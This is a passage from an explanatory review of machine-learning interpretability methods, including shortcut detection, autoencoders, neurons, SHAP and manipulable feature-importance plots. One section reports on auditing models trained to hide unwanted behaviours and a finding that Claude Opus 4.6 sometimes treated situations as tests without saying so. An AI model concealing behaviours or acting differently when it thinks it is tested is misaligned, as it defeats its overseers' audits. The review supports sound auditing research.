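| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 | no | no |

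The cue most strongly associated with its label had no significant effect on either model. Ravuru and Srivastava correctly conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it, but this cue is weak evidence for that. The estimated fall was nearly as large as for negation, and the cue appears in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few rewrites to reach significance. The three cues that lacked a significant effect only on RoBERTa are better evidence, because their effects on that model were close to zero.

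The method also has to avoid false alarms. On two collections of film reviews, words like "excellent" and "stupid" were strongly associated with the label, but the rewrites confirmed none of the 13 cues that occurred often enough to test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the task measures. However, the rewrites had to keep the sentiment, so a model could still recognise praise after "excellent" was replaced. The result shows that the model did not depend on those particular words.

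In a dataset of toxic comments, the rewrites confirmed all ten cues for both models. Several cues were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation. When GPT-4o removed these mentions, the predicted probability of toxicity fell by 43 to 52 points in one BERT run. The largest fall, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a model that responds to them may be working properly. The rewrites show which cues a model relies on, but someone still has to judge whether it should rely on them.

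When several cues occur together, GPT-4o usually removes them all at once, so Δp can overstate the effect of each. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label. The confirmed cues were still useful for repair. The best of several methods for reducing BERT's reliance on them raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test in which shared words are often misleading.

UNMASK can find only shortcuts that a line of code can express, which rules out most shortcuts based on topic or style. In the biographies, a cue such as "she" is easy to write as code, but the training data contained no female professors, so the screening test would have had almost no cases to examine. An investigator could skip the screening and rewrite the nurses' biographies to be about men, or look inside the model as Marks and colleagues did.

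### Searching for a behaviour that someone has hidden

In both studies, the investigators knew which task the model was failing. An auditor may instead have to find out whether a model has an unwanted behaviour that ordinary prompts do not reveal. Researchers practise this on models they have trained to misbehave.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic that replaces lists of features with ordinary sentences. One copy of the language model describes a layer's activity in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents with the alternatives, and could succeed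 without seeing the model's training data. The test is harder without that data because agents can't search it for unusual documents.

The reward does not require the descriptions to be true. Two copies trained together could learn wording that helps reconstruction but misleads a human reader. When Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. Because the descriptions can be false, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with independent methods.

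An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can also compare the two. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron before and after further training that had given a model a hidden behaviour, and the differences helped an auditor find that behaviour. The earlier version serves as the expectation, so nobody has to write one down, and any change the developers did not intend is a surprise. But the comparison won't reveal a fault that both versions share.

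This work is becoming more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's team has moved from trying to decompose models completely towards catching and explaining misbehaviour now.

### An unexpected signal for Alzheimer's disease

Researchers can also treat a surprising internal feature as a discovery about the world. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes one such case. The company, which studies the inside of AI models, examined Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter DNA model built by Prima Mente. A classifier built on Pleiades distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it, using short fragments of DNA from dead cells in their blood. The classifier was trained on data from 81 people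 in an Oxford study.

Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, a chemical marking on DNA, so the researchers expected methylation to be the most important signal. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and ranked its features by their effect on the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

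Goodfire then tested whether fragment length alone could support a diagnosis. The team computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 measurements per person. They resampled the training group 100 times and kept the 11 measurements that were useful in at least 90 of the samples. A logistic regression on these 11 had an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. Models based on methylation or on the types of cell the DNA came from had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.54, and combining all three kinds of measurement gave an AUC of 0.84.

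With 25 people, these numbers are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for fragment length runs from 0.56 to 0.95, and the one for methylation from 0.29 to 0.79. The intervals overlap so much that length may not be the better signal.

The surprise could also come from a confounder, something other than the disease that differed between patients and controls. Goodfire took several precautions:

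- The patients and controls in the training data were similar in age and sex, so neither is a likely explanation.
- The team replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's 354 regions. A fault in sample handling that lengthened every fragment equally would leave the ranks unchanged and so could not help the classifier. One that affected some regions more than others still could.
- The second group of people came from a different study, with its own collection and sequencing. A quirk of the Oxford samples would probably not have helped there, but a difference between patients and controls that both studies shared would have.
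- The classifier scored 0.51 on data about Parkinson's disease, no better than guessing. This counts against a general effect of brain disease, or of being a patient, provided that the Parkinson's samples were collected in a similar way.

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may still reflect a confounder and that laboratory experiments would be needed to establish a biological cause. Similarly, the pneumonia researchers could not use the model to confirm the doctors' explanation of the asthma result.

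The logistic regression is a new model, so its success does not prove that Pleiades uses fragment length in the same way. Changing the fragment lengths in the input to Pleiades and checking whether the diagnosis changes would test that directly.

### What a feature's label can miss

All of these investigations depend on people or programs describing internal features correctly. Marks and colleagues asked volunteer machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable features were from 0 to 100. The autoencoder features most important to the biography classifier averaged 81.5, and the corresponding neurons averaged 36.0. But volunteers could find a feature clear and still label it wrongly. They often described a feature by topic and overlooked grammar, writing "text about politics" where "plural nouns" might have been correct.

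A label based only on what activates a feature can also miss the feature's effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John, so an auditor looking for the cause of an odd answer about John would have passed over the neuron. Marks and colleagues reduced this risk by also looking at the words each feature made more or less likely.

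The autoencoder is another source of error, because it is a second model trained to imitate the first. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers should study neurons directly. Cammarata thinks neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things largely because researchers' tools were weak and early networks had design problems. One neuron that responds to the Titanic also seemed to have several unrelated jobs, until researchers noticed that it often predicts that "boat" comes next. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, but cautions that the figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

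Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This task is easier than the one the biographies posed. A description such as "medical text" would pass this test for a neuron that responds only to female nurses, and an auditor who trusted that description would keep a gender feature in the classifier. In a stricter test, the team replaced a neuron's activity with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

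The case for neurons seems to conflict with the biography experiment, where neurons did much worse. Marks and colleagues also found, on a grammar task, that fewer than 100 autoencoder features explained most of Pythia's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can give explanations as compact as those from autoencoders. The results may differ partly because the studies define "neuron" differently. Marks and colleagues counted any single number in a layer's activity, including numbers in the main stream. The newer studies count only the hidden units inside one type of component, each of which switches on or off in response to its input. Repeating the biography experiment with those units would be a fairer comparison.

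Other researchers doubt that large models are as readable as Cammarata suggests. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron in a large model had a correct label, an auditor would have to judge far more of them than the 67 features that the investigators of the biography classifier had to read.

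## Credit and insurance models in which correlated features distort the ranking

Unlike the features inside a language model, the columns in a bank's customer table have names, so nobody has to work out what they mean. Importance scores can still mislead, because features such as income, credit limit and loan size tend to rise and fall together. Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, tested how much this matters.

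The researchers generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In one, the features were independent. In the other, most pairs were weakly correlated and a few strongly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.2, which they say is typical of credit-risk data. The label was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the weights gave the true ranking. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network on each dataset, and ranked the features using SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They ran the experiment 500 times.

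To compare each ranking with the true one, they used Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. If a method ranks the most important of ten features last and moves the other nine up one place, ρ is 0.45.

With independent features, every method scored close to 1. With correlated features, the median was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs were negative. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest weights fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and features with almost no weight took the top places. A bank usually has one dataset and one model, which is equivalent to a single run, so it can't tell whether its ranking is one of the bad ones.

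These numbers make the explanation methods look worse than they are, because the true ranking describes the data and not the trained models. A model may rely on one feature in place of another correlated with it, and an accurate explanation of that model would still lose points in this comparison.

### Two features with the same information

Suppose that income and credit limit are identical once both are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Creditworthiness is twice this shared value plus 1.5 times a record of on-time payments, which is on the same scale and unrelated to income. A linear model makes the same predictions for every real customer whether it puts the weight of 2 on income, puts it on credit limit, or gives each a weight of 1.

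Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that a feature's permutation importance in a linear model is proportional to the square of its weight. Shuffling a feature with weight β and unit variance raises the average squared error by 2β².

| Where the model puts the weight | Income | Credit limit | On-time payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Credit limit | 0 | 8 | 4.5 |
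| Half on each | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |

When the model splits the weight between income and credit limit, on-time payments move to first place and income looks surprisingly unimportant. Income's average Shapley value is proportional to its weight, so it would fall by half instead of three quarters, but on-time payments would still come first. Shuffling income and credit limit together, so that each customer gets both of another customer's values, gives the pair a score of 8 in all three models.

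When two features are near-duplicates, which one a real algorithm uses often depends on which gives the simpler model. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, simulates 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. SHAP ranked advertising spending among the top three features of a boosted-tree model, although the spending had no effect on renewal in the simulation. The company spent more on advertising to customers who used the product heavily or had recently had an upgrade, so the advertising column combined information about two real causes of renewal.

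SHAP correctly showed that the model used advertising spending. Two other results looked much stranger. Customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts were less likely to. Both patterns were real. Heavy users find more bugs, and sales staff offer discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. An expert looking only for surprises would have investigated bugs and discounts and passed over advertising, even though Dillon and colleagues point out that a company could easily have acted on the advertising result. None of these three results would be a fault in a model used only to forecast renewals.

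### Customers who could not exist

Shuffling income but not credit limit creates customers with very low incomes and very high limits. The training data contains no such customers, so the model has to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

In one example, a random forest is trained on 200 cases with two features. The label depends only on x₁, but x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with it, so nearly all the cases lie along a diagonal from "both low" to "both high". Each tree predicts the average label of the training cases that fall in the same box as the new case. If a box covers the empty corner where x₁ is high and x₂ is low, its training cases must come from one end of the diagonal or the other. Moving a case into that corner by changing only x₂ can therefore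 change the prediction, so x₂ appears to matter.

In a larger simulation, the label was a weighted sum of ten features, and only x₁ and x₂ were correlated. Five features, including those two, had a weight of 1. With a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above the other three features with that weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression kept the correct order, because a linear model extends the same straight line into regions without data. A larger dataset removed the distortion when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

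Correlation therefore made features look too important here, whereas splitting the weight made income look less important than it was. Because the error can go either way, an analyst can't correct it by moving all correlated features up the ranking or all of them down.

Hooker and Mentch recommend measures that avoid impossible cases. Conditional importance replaces a customer's income with a value plausible given the customer's other features. It measures how much the existing model relies on information in income that the other features don't provide. Retraining the model without income shows whether the bank needs to collect it. A variant shuffles income before retraining, so the new model has the same number of features as the old one.

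All of these methods give low scores to near-duplicate features. In a linear model with normally distributed features, a correlation of r multiplies the conditional score by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the unrestricted score. With the exact copies above, income scores zero even when the model puts all its weight on income. A model may therefore still rely on a suspicious feature that has a low conditional score. Hooker and Mentch advise removing or shuffling pairs jointly and retraining, since no combination of single-feature scores can recover the importance of the pair.

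Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features in real data. Temperature looked important under the usual shuffling measure but quite unimportant when they retrained the model after shuffling. An analyst who kept only the top features by the usual measure might have chosen temperature over the year feature.

Researchers are still working on replacements. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose two kinds of restricted importance score and a restricted version of accumulated local effects, an alternative to partial dependence. To compute accumulated local effects for a feature such as age, an analyst takes the customers in a narrow age band, changes each customer's age from the bottom of the band to the top, and averages the change in the prediction. Adding up these averages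 over successive bands gives a curve without requiring a prediction for a 70-year-old whose age has been changed to 20.

### A flat curve for drivers' age

Under their guidelines, American insurance regulators expect insurers to submit plots showing how each feature affects a tree-based pricing model's output. If the curve for a sensitive feature such as age is flat, the model appears to treat age groups equally. In a 2026 article for the Wharton business school, Huang and Hooker warn that the curve can be flat even when the model treats the groups differently.

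*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) trained boosted trees on 99,918 French motor insurance records to predict the number of claims from 14 features. Drivers' age and years holding a licence had a correlation of 0.92. The partial dependence calculation changes only a driver's age, so the curve's point for age 20 includes people with 40 years of driving experience.

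Xin and colleagues altered the model so that its curves for age and vehicle value became almost flat, while its predictions for real policyholders stayed largely the same. Explanations can therefore be manipulated, so a flat curve supplied by the company that built the model is weak evidence of equal treatment.

The curves could be altered without strong correlations between features. In data on criminal defendants, the curves for age and race could be made to look neutral even though the strongest correlation between age and another feature was −0.58. In an artificial dataset where every pair of features had a correlation of only 0.3, the altered model kept about 92% of the original predictions. The curve for a feature with a real effect became nearly flat, while a feature with no effect on the label appeared to have a strong one. Permutation importance also rose for the irrelevant feature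 and fell for the relevant one.

The researchers set out to produce these plots, so the results do not show how often an honest insurer's curve would mislead. But a flat curve can hide unequal treatment even without manipulation. Suppose a model ignores age and predicts 0.2 claims a year for drivers who have held a licence for less than three years and 0.1 for everyone else. If a tenth of drivers are in the first group, the curve for age is flat at 0.11, yet every 19-year-old gets a prediction of 0.2. The curve correctly shows that changing age alone has no effect, but it does not show a regulator whether young people pay more.

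The same is true of features the model never receives. Cickovic and Serafino recall the Apple Card dispute of 2019, in which women appeared to get lower credit limits than men with similar profiles. Gender was not an input to the model, so it could not have appeared in any ranking of the model's features.

Huang and Hooker advise comparing the model's outputs for groups of real customers, such as age bands. In the example above, this would reveal the difference but not whether it is justified. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, the pair later found that standard statistical tests for discrimination in insurance pricing can also mask bias.

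Plotting a separate curve for each person can show effects that cancel out in the average. In the data on defendants, the individual curves revealed the altered model, but only when Xin and colleagues plotted all of them. Curves for the 10th and 90th percentiles hid most of the anomaly.

### The dispute over Shapley values

*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article by Marques-Silva and Huang in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that Shapley values can mislead even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact.

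The example is a small decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. Honours students always get a prediction of 1. Among the others, arts students get 7 if they come from an urban household and 4 if they don't, and everyone else gets 0. One honours student comes from an urban household and studies science. Only her honours status affects her prediction, since changing her household or her subject would leave it at 1.

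Computing the Shapley values involves treating every combination of features as equally likely and averaging the output over the unknown features. The table gives the effect of learning that she is an honours student.

| Already known | Average before | Average after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17/12 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Urban household | 5/3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Science | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Urban household and science | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |

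The weighted falls and rises cancel, so honours status gets a Shapley value of exactly 0. Urban household gets 0.08 and science gets −0.5. If the predictions for arts students without honours are 3 and 2 instead of 7 and 4, honours status ranks first, even though this student and her prediction stay the same.

Marques-Silva and Huang also checked every non-constant function of four yes/no features. More than 99% had at least one case with a misleading score of some kind, but none had the complete reversal seen in the student example. These percentages weight all the functions equally, so they do not show how often a model trained on real data would have the problem.

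In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) show that misleading scores also occur in a continuous model, which matters because real models often have smooth outputs. In their example with two numerical features, the feature that decides whether the prediction changes still scores 0, while the other scores 0.5. They also quote researchers who use SHAP and defend it by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its role in discoveries published in leading journals. They reply that popularity does not establish rigour, and want the main conclusions of many studies based on SHAP reassessed.

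Much of the disagreement is about what "important" means. Shapley values divide up the difference between this student's prediction, 1, and the average prediction, 17/12. Learning that she studies science lowers the expected number of activities, because it rules out the busy arts students. The critics ask which features are enough to guarantee the prediction. Their question is often more useful for finding faults, because it is closer to what a confirming test checks. Changing this student's subject would not change the prediction, so the large score for science would be a false alarm.

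*On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024), by the same three researchers, keeps Shapley's formula and traces the fault to the quantity that SHAP divides among the features. It replaces the average output with 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Honours status then gets a score of 1, and the other two features get 0. For numerical predictions, however, someone has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. For complex models, the software checks the guarantee only within a sample of cases.

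Létoffé and colleagues compared this corrected version with SHAP on 11 datasets. On their scale, where 1 means the same features at the top in the same order, the average agreement ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a simple dataset of iris flowers, so their finding of "essentially no correlation" between the rankings is too strong. Low agreement also can't show which version is better, since the two versions measure different things.

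Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct a model that clearly uses a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every case that can occur. They also prove that an analyst can safely drop a feature with a small average SHAP value after shuffling every column of the data separately before running SHAP.

This result is compatible with Hooker and Mentch, even though it comes from data deliberately filled with impossible customers, if the analyst uses the shuffled scores only to rule out a feature as a source of failure. A score near zero means that the model barely responds to the feature anywhere, including among real customers. A high score may come entirely from customers who could not exist, so it is not a reason to conclude that the model is flawed.

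Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that whoever provides an explanation should test it and state its limits, because SHAP values can be unstable for complex models and readers cannot tell when they are. Their example for a German loan dataset uses another kind of explanation, which advises a rejected applicant to save 100 marks. The accompanying card states that this advice holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a change of job could also alter the decision.

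### Checks before calling a ranking surprising

An analyst can start by retraining the model with several random seeds and on several random resamples of the customers, then comparing each feature's rank across runs. If income ranks first in some runs and tenth in others, its rank in any one run means little. A steady rank can also mislead, because an algorithm may choose the same one of two near-duplicate features every time. Training a different type of model can reveal this.

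The retrained models also give an interval for each score. Many tools instead compute an interval by repeating the shuffle on one model, which captures only the randomness of the shuffling. Hooker and Mentch note that shuffling measures are statistically very stable, so this interval can be narrow even when the score is misleading. Xin and colleagues make a similar distinction for partial dependence curves, where resampling the data for a fixed model leaves out the variation between models.

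The analyst should then rank the same features with several methods, including at least one that does not create impossible cases. SHAP in its usual form, permutation importance and partial dependence all combine feature values that may never occur together, so their results can agree because they share this flaw. Retraining the model without the feature gives a more independent comparison. If the result differs from the others, the analyst should check whether another feature carries the same information before concluding that either method is wrong.

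Analysts should score correlated features as a group. SHAP's software can supplement its importance chart with a tree that joins features carrying the same information about the label. Cickovic and Serafino suggest groups that people can interpret, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, but warn that defining them can become a research task in its own right. Analysts should fix the groups before seeing the scores, since a different grouping could make almost any feature look more or less important.

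The analyst can also estimate how often a false surprise would occur in the bank's own data. To do this, the analyst keeps the real customers' features and generates new labels from a formula with known weights, much as Chang and colleagues did with the pneumonia records. The analyst then trains and explains the model on many such datasets and counts how often an irrelevant feature reaches the top of the ranking. If a feature with a weight of zero reaches the top ten in 100 of 500 runs, finding an unexpected feature there in the real model is weak evidence of a fault.

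## Experiments on whether explanations expose planted shortcuts

An analyst who generates labels from a known formula can count how often a feature ranking misleads. Researchers can similarly test explanations of image and audio models by planting a shortcut in the training data, confirming that the model has learned it, and checking whether the explanations reveal it. They can also check for false alarms by explaining a model that has not learned the shortcut.

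### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known experiment of this kind gave an encouraging result. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

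The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each picture that supported the prediction, and answered again. Three evaluators decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

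| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations may account for only part of this change. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have thought harder because they were asked the same question again. The two mistakes were also strong clues, which an auditor wouldn't have if all the data fit the shortcut.

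Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger wolf-husky test with comparison groups. Participants studied pictures along with the model's predictions, then had to predict the model's answers on new pictures without any help. Each group of 30 people studied with one of six kinds of heatmap, with no heatmap, or with a dummy heatmap that highlighted eye-catching areas and had nothing to do with the model. The usefulness of a heatmap is

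utility = accuracy of people who studied with it / accuracy of people who studied without one

Over three sessions, people without heatmaps predicted the model's answer 62% of the time on average. With Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of a picture, accuracy was 82%, a utility of 1.34. The two least useful methods scored 1.06, and the dummy scored 0.95. So the benefit in the original study was probably real, but it depends heavily on the method.

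Utility also depends on the task. When people had to learn how a network told leaves apart, utility ranged from 1.05 to 1.13. On a set of ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified, it ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, so no method helped people understand the failures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which restates these experiments, suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The dummy heatmaps are modest evidence for this, since they lowered people's scores by three or four percentage points in two of the tasks but didn't lower them in the third.

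### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied harder cases than snow, which is easy to see and appeared in the pictures the students looked at. They planted three shortcuts (a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The networks had to predict an age category, a grade of arthritis and a breed, respectively. Each shortcut marked only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty.

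The researchers first had to establish which networks relied on the shortcut. They took pictures that lacked the tag and that the network did not assign to the tagged class, added the tag, and calculated

spurious score = pictures now assigned to the tagged class / all pictures tested

If 90 of 100 pictures switch, the score is 0.9. A network counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. The comparison therefore leaves out networks that rely only partly on a shortcut.

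They then measured how similar pairs of heatmaps looked, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made four comparisons:

- **Known shortcut:** the faulty network's heatmap for a tagged picture, against an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
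- **Unknown shortcut:** the heatmaps of a faulty and a normal network for the same untagged picture. A high score means that someone with only untagged pictures would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** the heatmaps of a normal and a faulty network for the same tagged picture. A high score is bad, because the normal network looks faulty.
- **False alarm against the ideal:** the normal network's heatmap for a tagged picture, against the ideal heatmap for the faulty one. A high score is bad here too.

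The table shows the results for the tag under two of the four heatmap methods. SmoothGrad averages the slope of the output over noisy copies of the picture, and guided backpropagation passes only positive signals back through the network. The results for the other two methods, plain slopes and Integrated Gradients, were always within 0.07 of SmoothGrad's.

| Pictures | Method | Known shortcut | Unknown shortcut | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal |
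|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knees | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The known-shortcut scores are misleading unless compared with the last column. On the knee X-rays, SmoothGrad's heatmaps matched the ideal about equally well whether the network relied on the tag (0.49) or ignored it (0.48), so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it. Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting a tag the network relied on, but it also had the highest false alarm scores.

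When the shortcut was the blur, the known-shortcut score was between 0.13 and 0.35 for every method and every kind of picture, so even someone who suspected the blur would have struggled to confirm it from a heatmap.

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heatmaps of untagged pictures do not reveal an unknown tag, but their figures support this less clearly. SmoothGrad's scores of 0.33 to 0.41 count as weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the heatmaps of faulty and normal networks did differ. Interpreting that difference would require knowing how much the heatmaps of two normal networks differ, and none of the four measures includes that comparison.

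They also tested a method that ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test picture, a faulty network's most influential training pictures tended to be tagged too, which is a useful clue if the auditor thinks to choose a tagged picture. A common check on such rankings measures the share of top-ranked pictures that belong to the same class as the test picture. This share was higher when the network was faulty, so the check could make someone more confident in a bad model.

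### Concept scores

A heatmap shows where the evidence for a prediction is, but the reader has to work out what feature it represents. Concept scores start from a named concept, such as "striped", and measure how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to that concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method as TCAV.

The user collects some pictures that show the concept and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activity of one layer. A simple linear classifier then finds a direction v that represents the concept, much as P-ClArC finds the direction of a source tag. For each picture x of a class such as "zebra", the next step is to measure how the class score h changes when the layer's activity moves slightly along v:

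S(x) = (slope of h at x) · v

concept score = pictures of the class with S(x) > 0 / all pictures of the class

Suppose the layer has only two numbers and "striped" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra picture, the zebra score rises by 2 for each unit of the first number and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. Then S is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so more stripes would raise the zebra score. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the concept score is 0.9. Only the sign of S counts, so a tiny effect can produce a high concept score if it is consistent.

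Any collection of pictures will produce a direction, though it may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, comparing against different random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

In one application, the scores surprised the doctor who reviewed them. A network that graded diabetic eye disease was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm when it identified mild cases, although doctors associate that sign with a more severe grade. Consistent with this sensitivity, the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor wanted to make it rely less on aneurysms for mild cases.

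Kim and colleagues also planted a shortcut by writing captions on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers. They trained four networks on versions of these pictures in which random words replaced different shares of the captions. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to see how much it relied on the picture itself. The concept scores closely followed this accuracy. The picture mattered more than the caption for taxis in all four networks, while the balance between the two shifted for cucumbers as the captions became less reliable.

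A concept score can only test a concept that somebody has thought of. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the tag and the stripes, the scores revealed both. When they tested only for the bones and joints that a radiologist would examine in a hand, the scores of faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. The scores did not reveal the blur even when they tested for it. Unlike heatmaps, however, concept scores did not make normal networks appear to rely on the tag.

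Adebayo and colleagues also tried software that proposes concepts by cutting pictures into segments and testing each kind of segment. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### What people notice with and without a hint

Kim and colleagues showed 50 people recruited online heatmaps from two of the caption networks. Each person rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The participants knew which two things to compare, and both were visible. The experiment did not test whether concept scores would have helped.

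Adebayo and colleagues included concept scores in a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on irrelevant signals and did not warn the other. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

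| What participants saw | Not told: normal model | Not told: faulty model | Told: normal model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants who had no hint did not clearly reject the faulty model with any of the three kinds of explanation. Their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, for each kind. People who saw only predictions gave the same model a 4, and the differences are reported as statistically significant. Heatmaps and concept scores therefore seem to have caused some doubt. Influential training pictures produced the same rating for both models, so they may only have made people more cautious in general. A middling rating could be enough to catch the fault if it leads a company to investigate.

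Among participants who were told about possible shortcuts, only those who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. This may be because concept scores label the suspicious signal and quantify it, whereas someone reading a heatmap has to judge how bright a patch must be to indicate a problem. The hint alone did not help, since participants who received it but saw only predictions rated the faulty model above the normal one.

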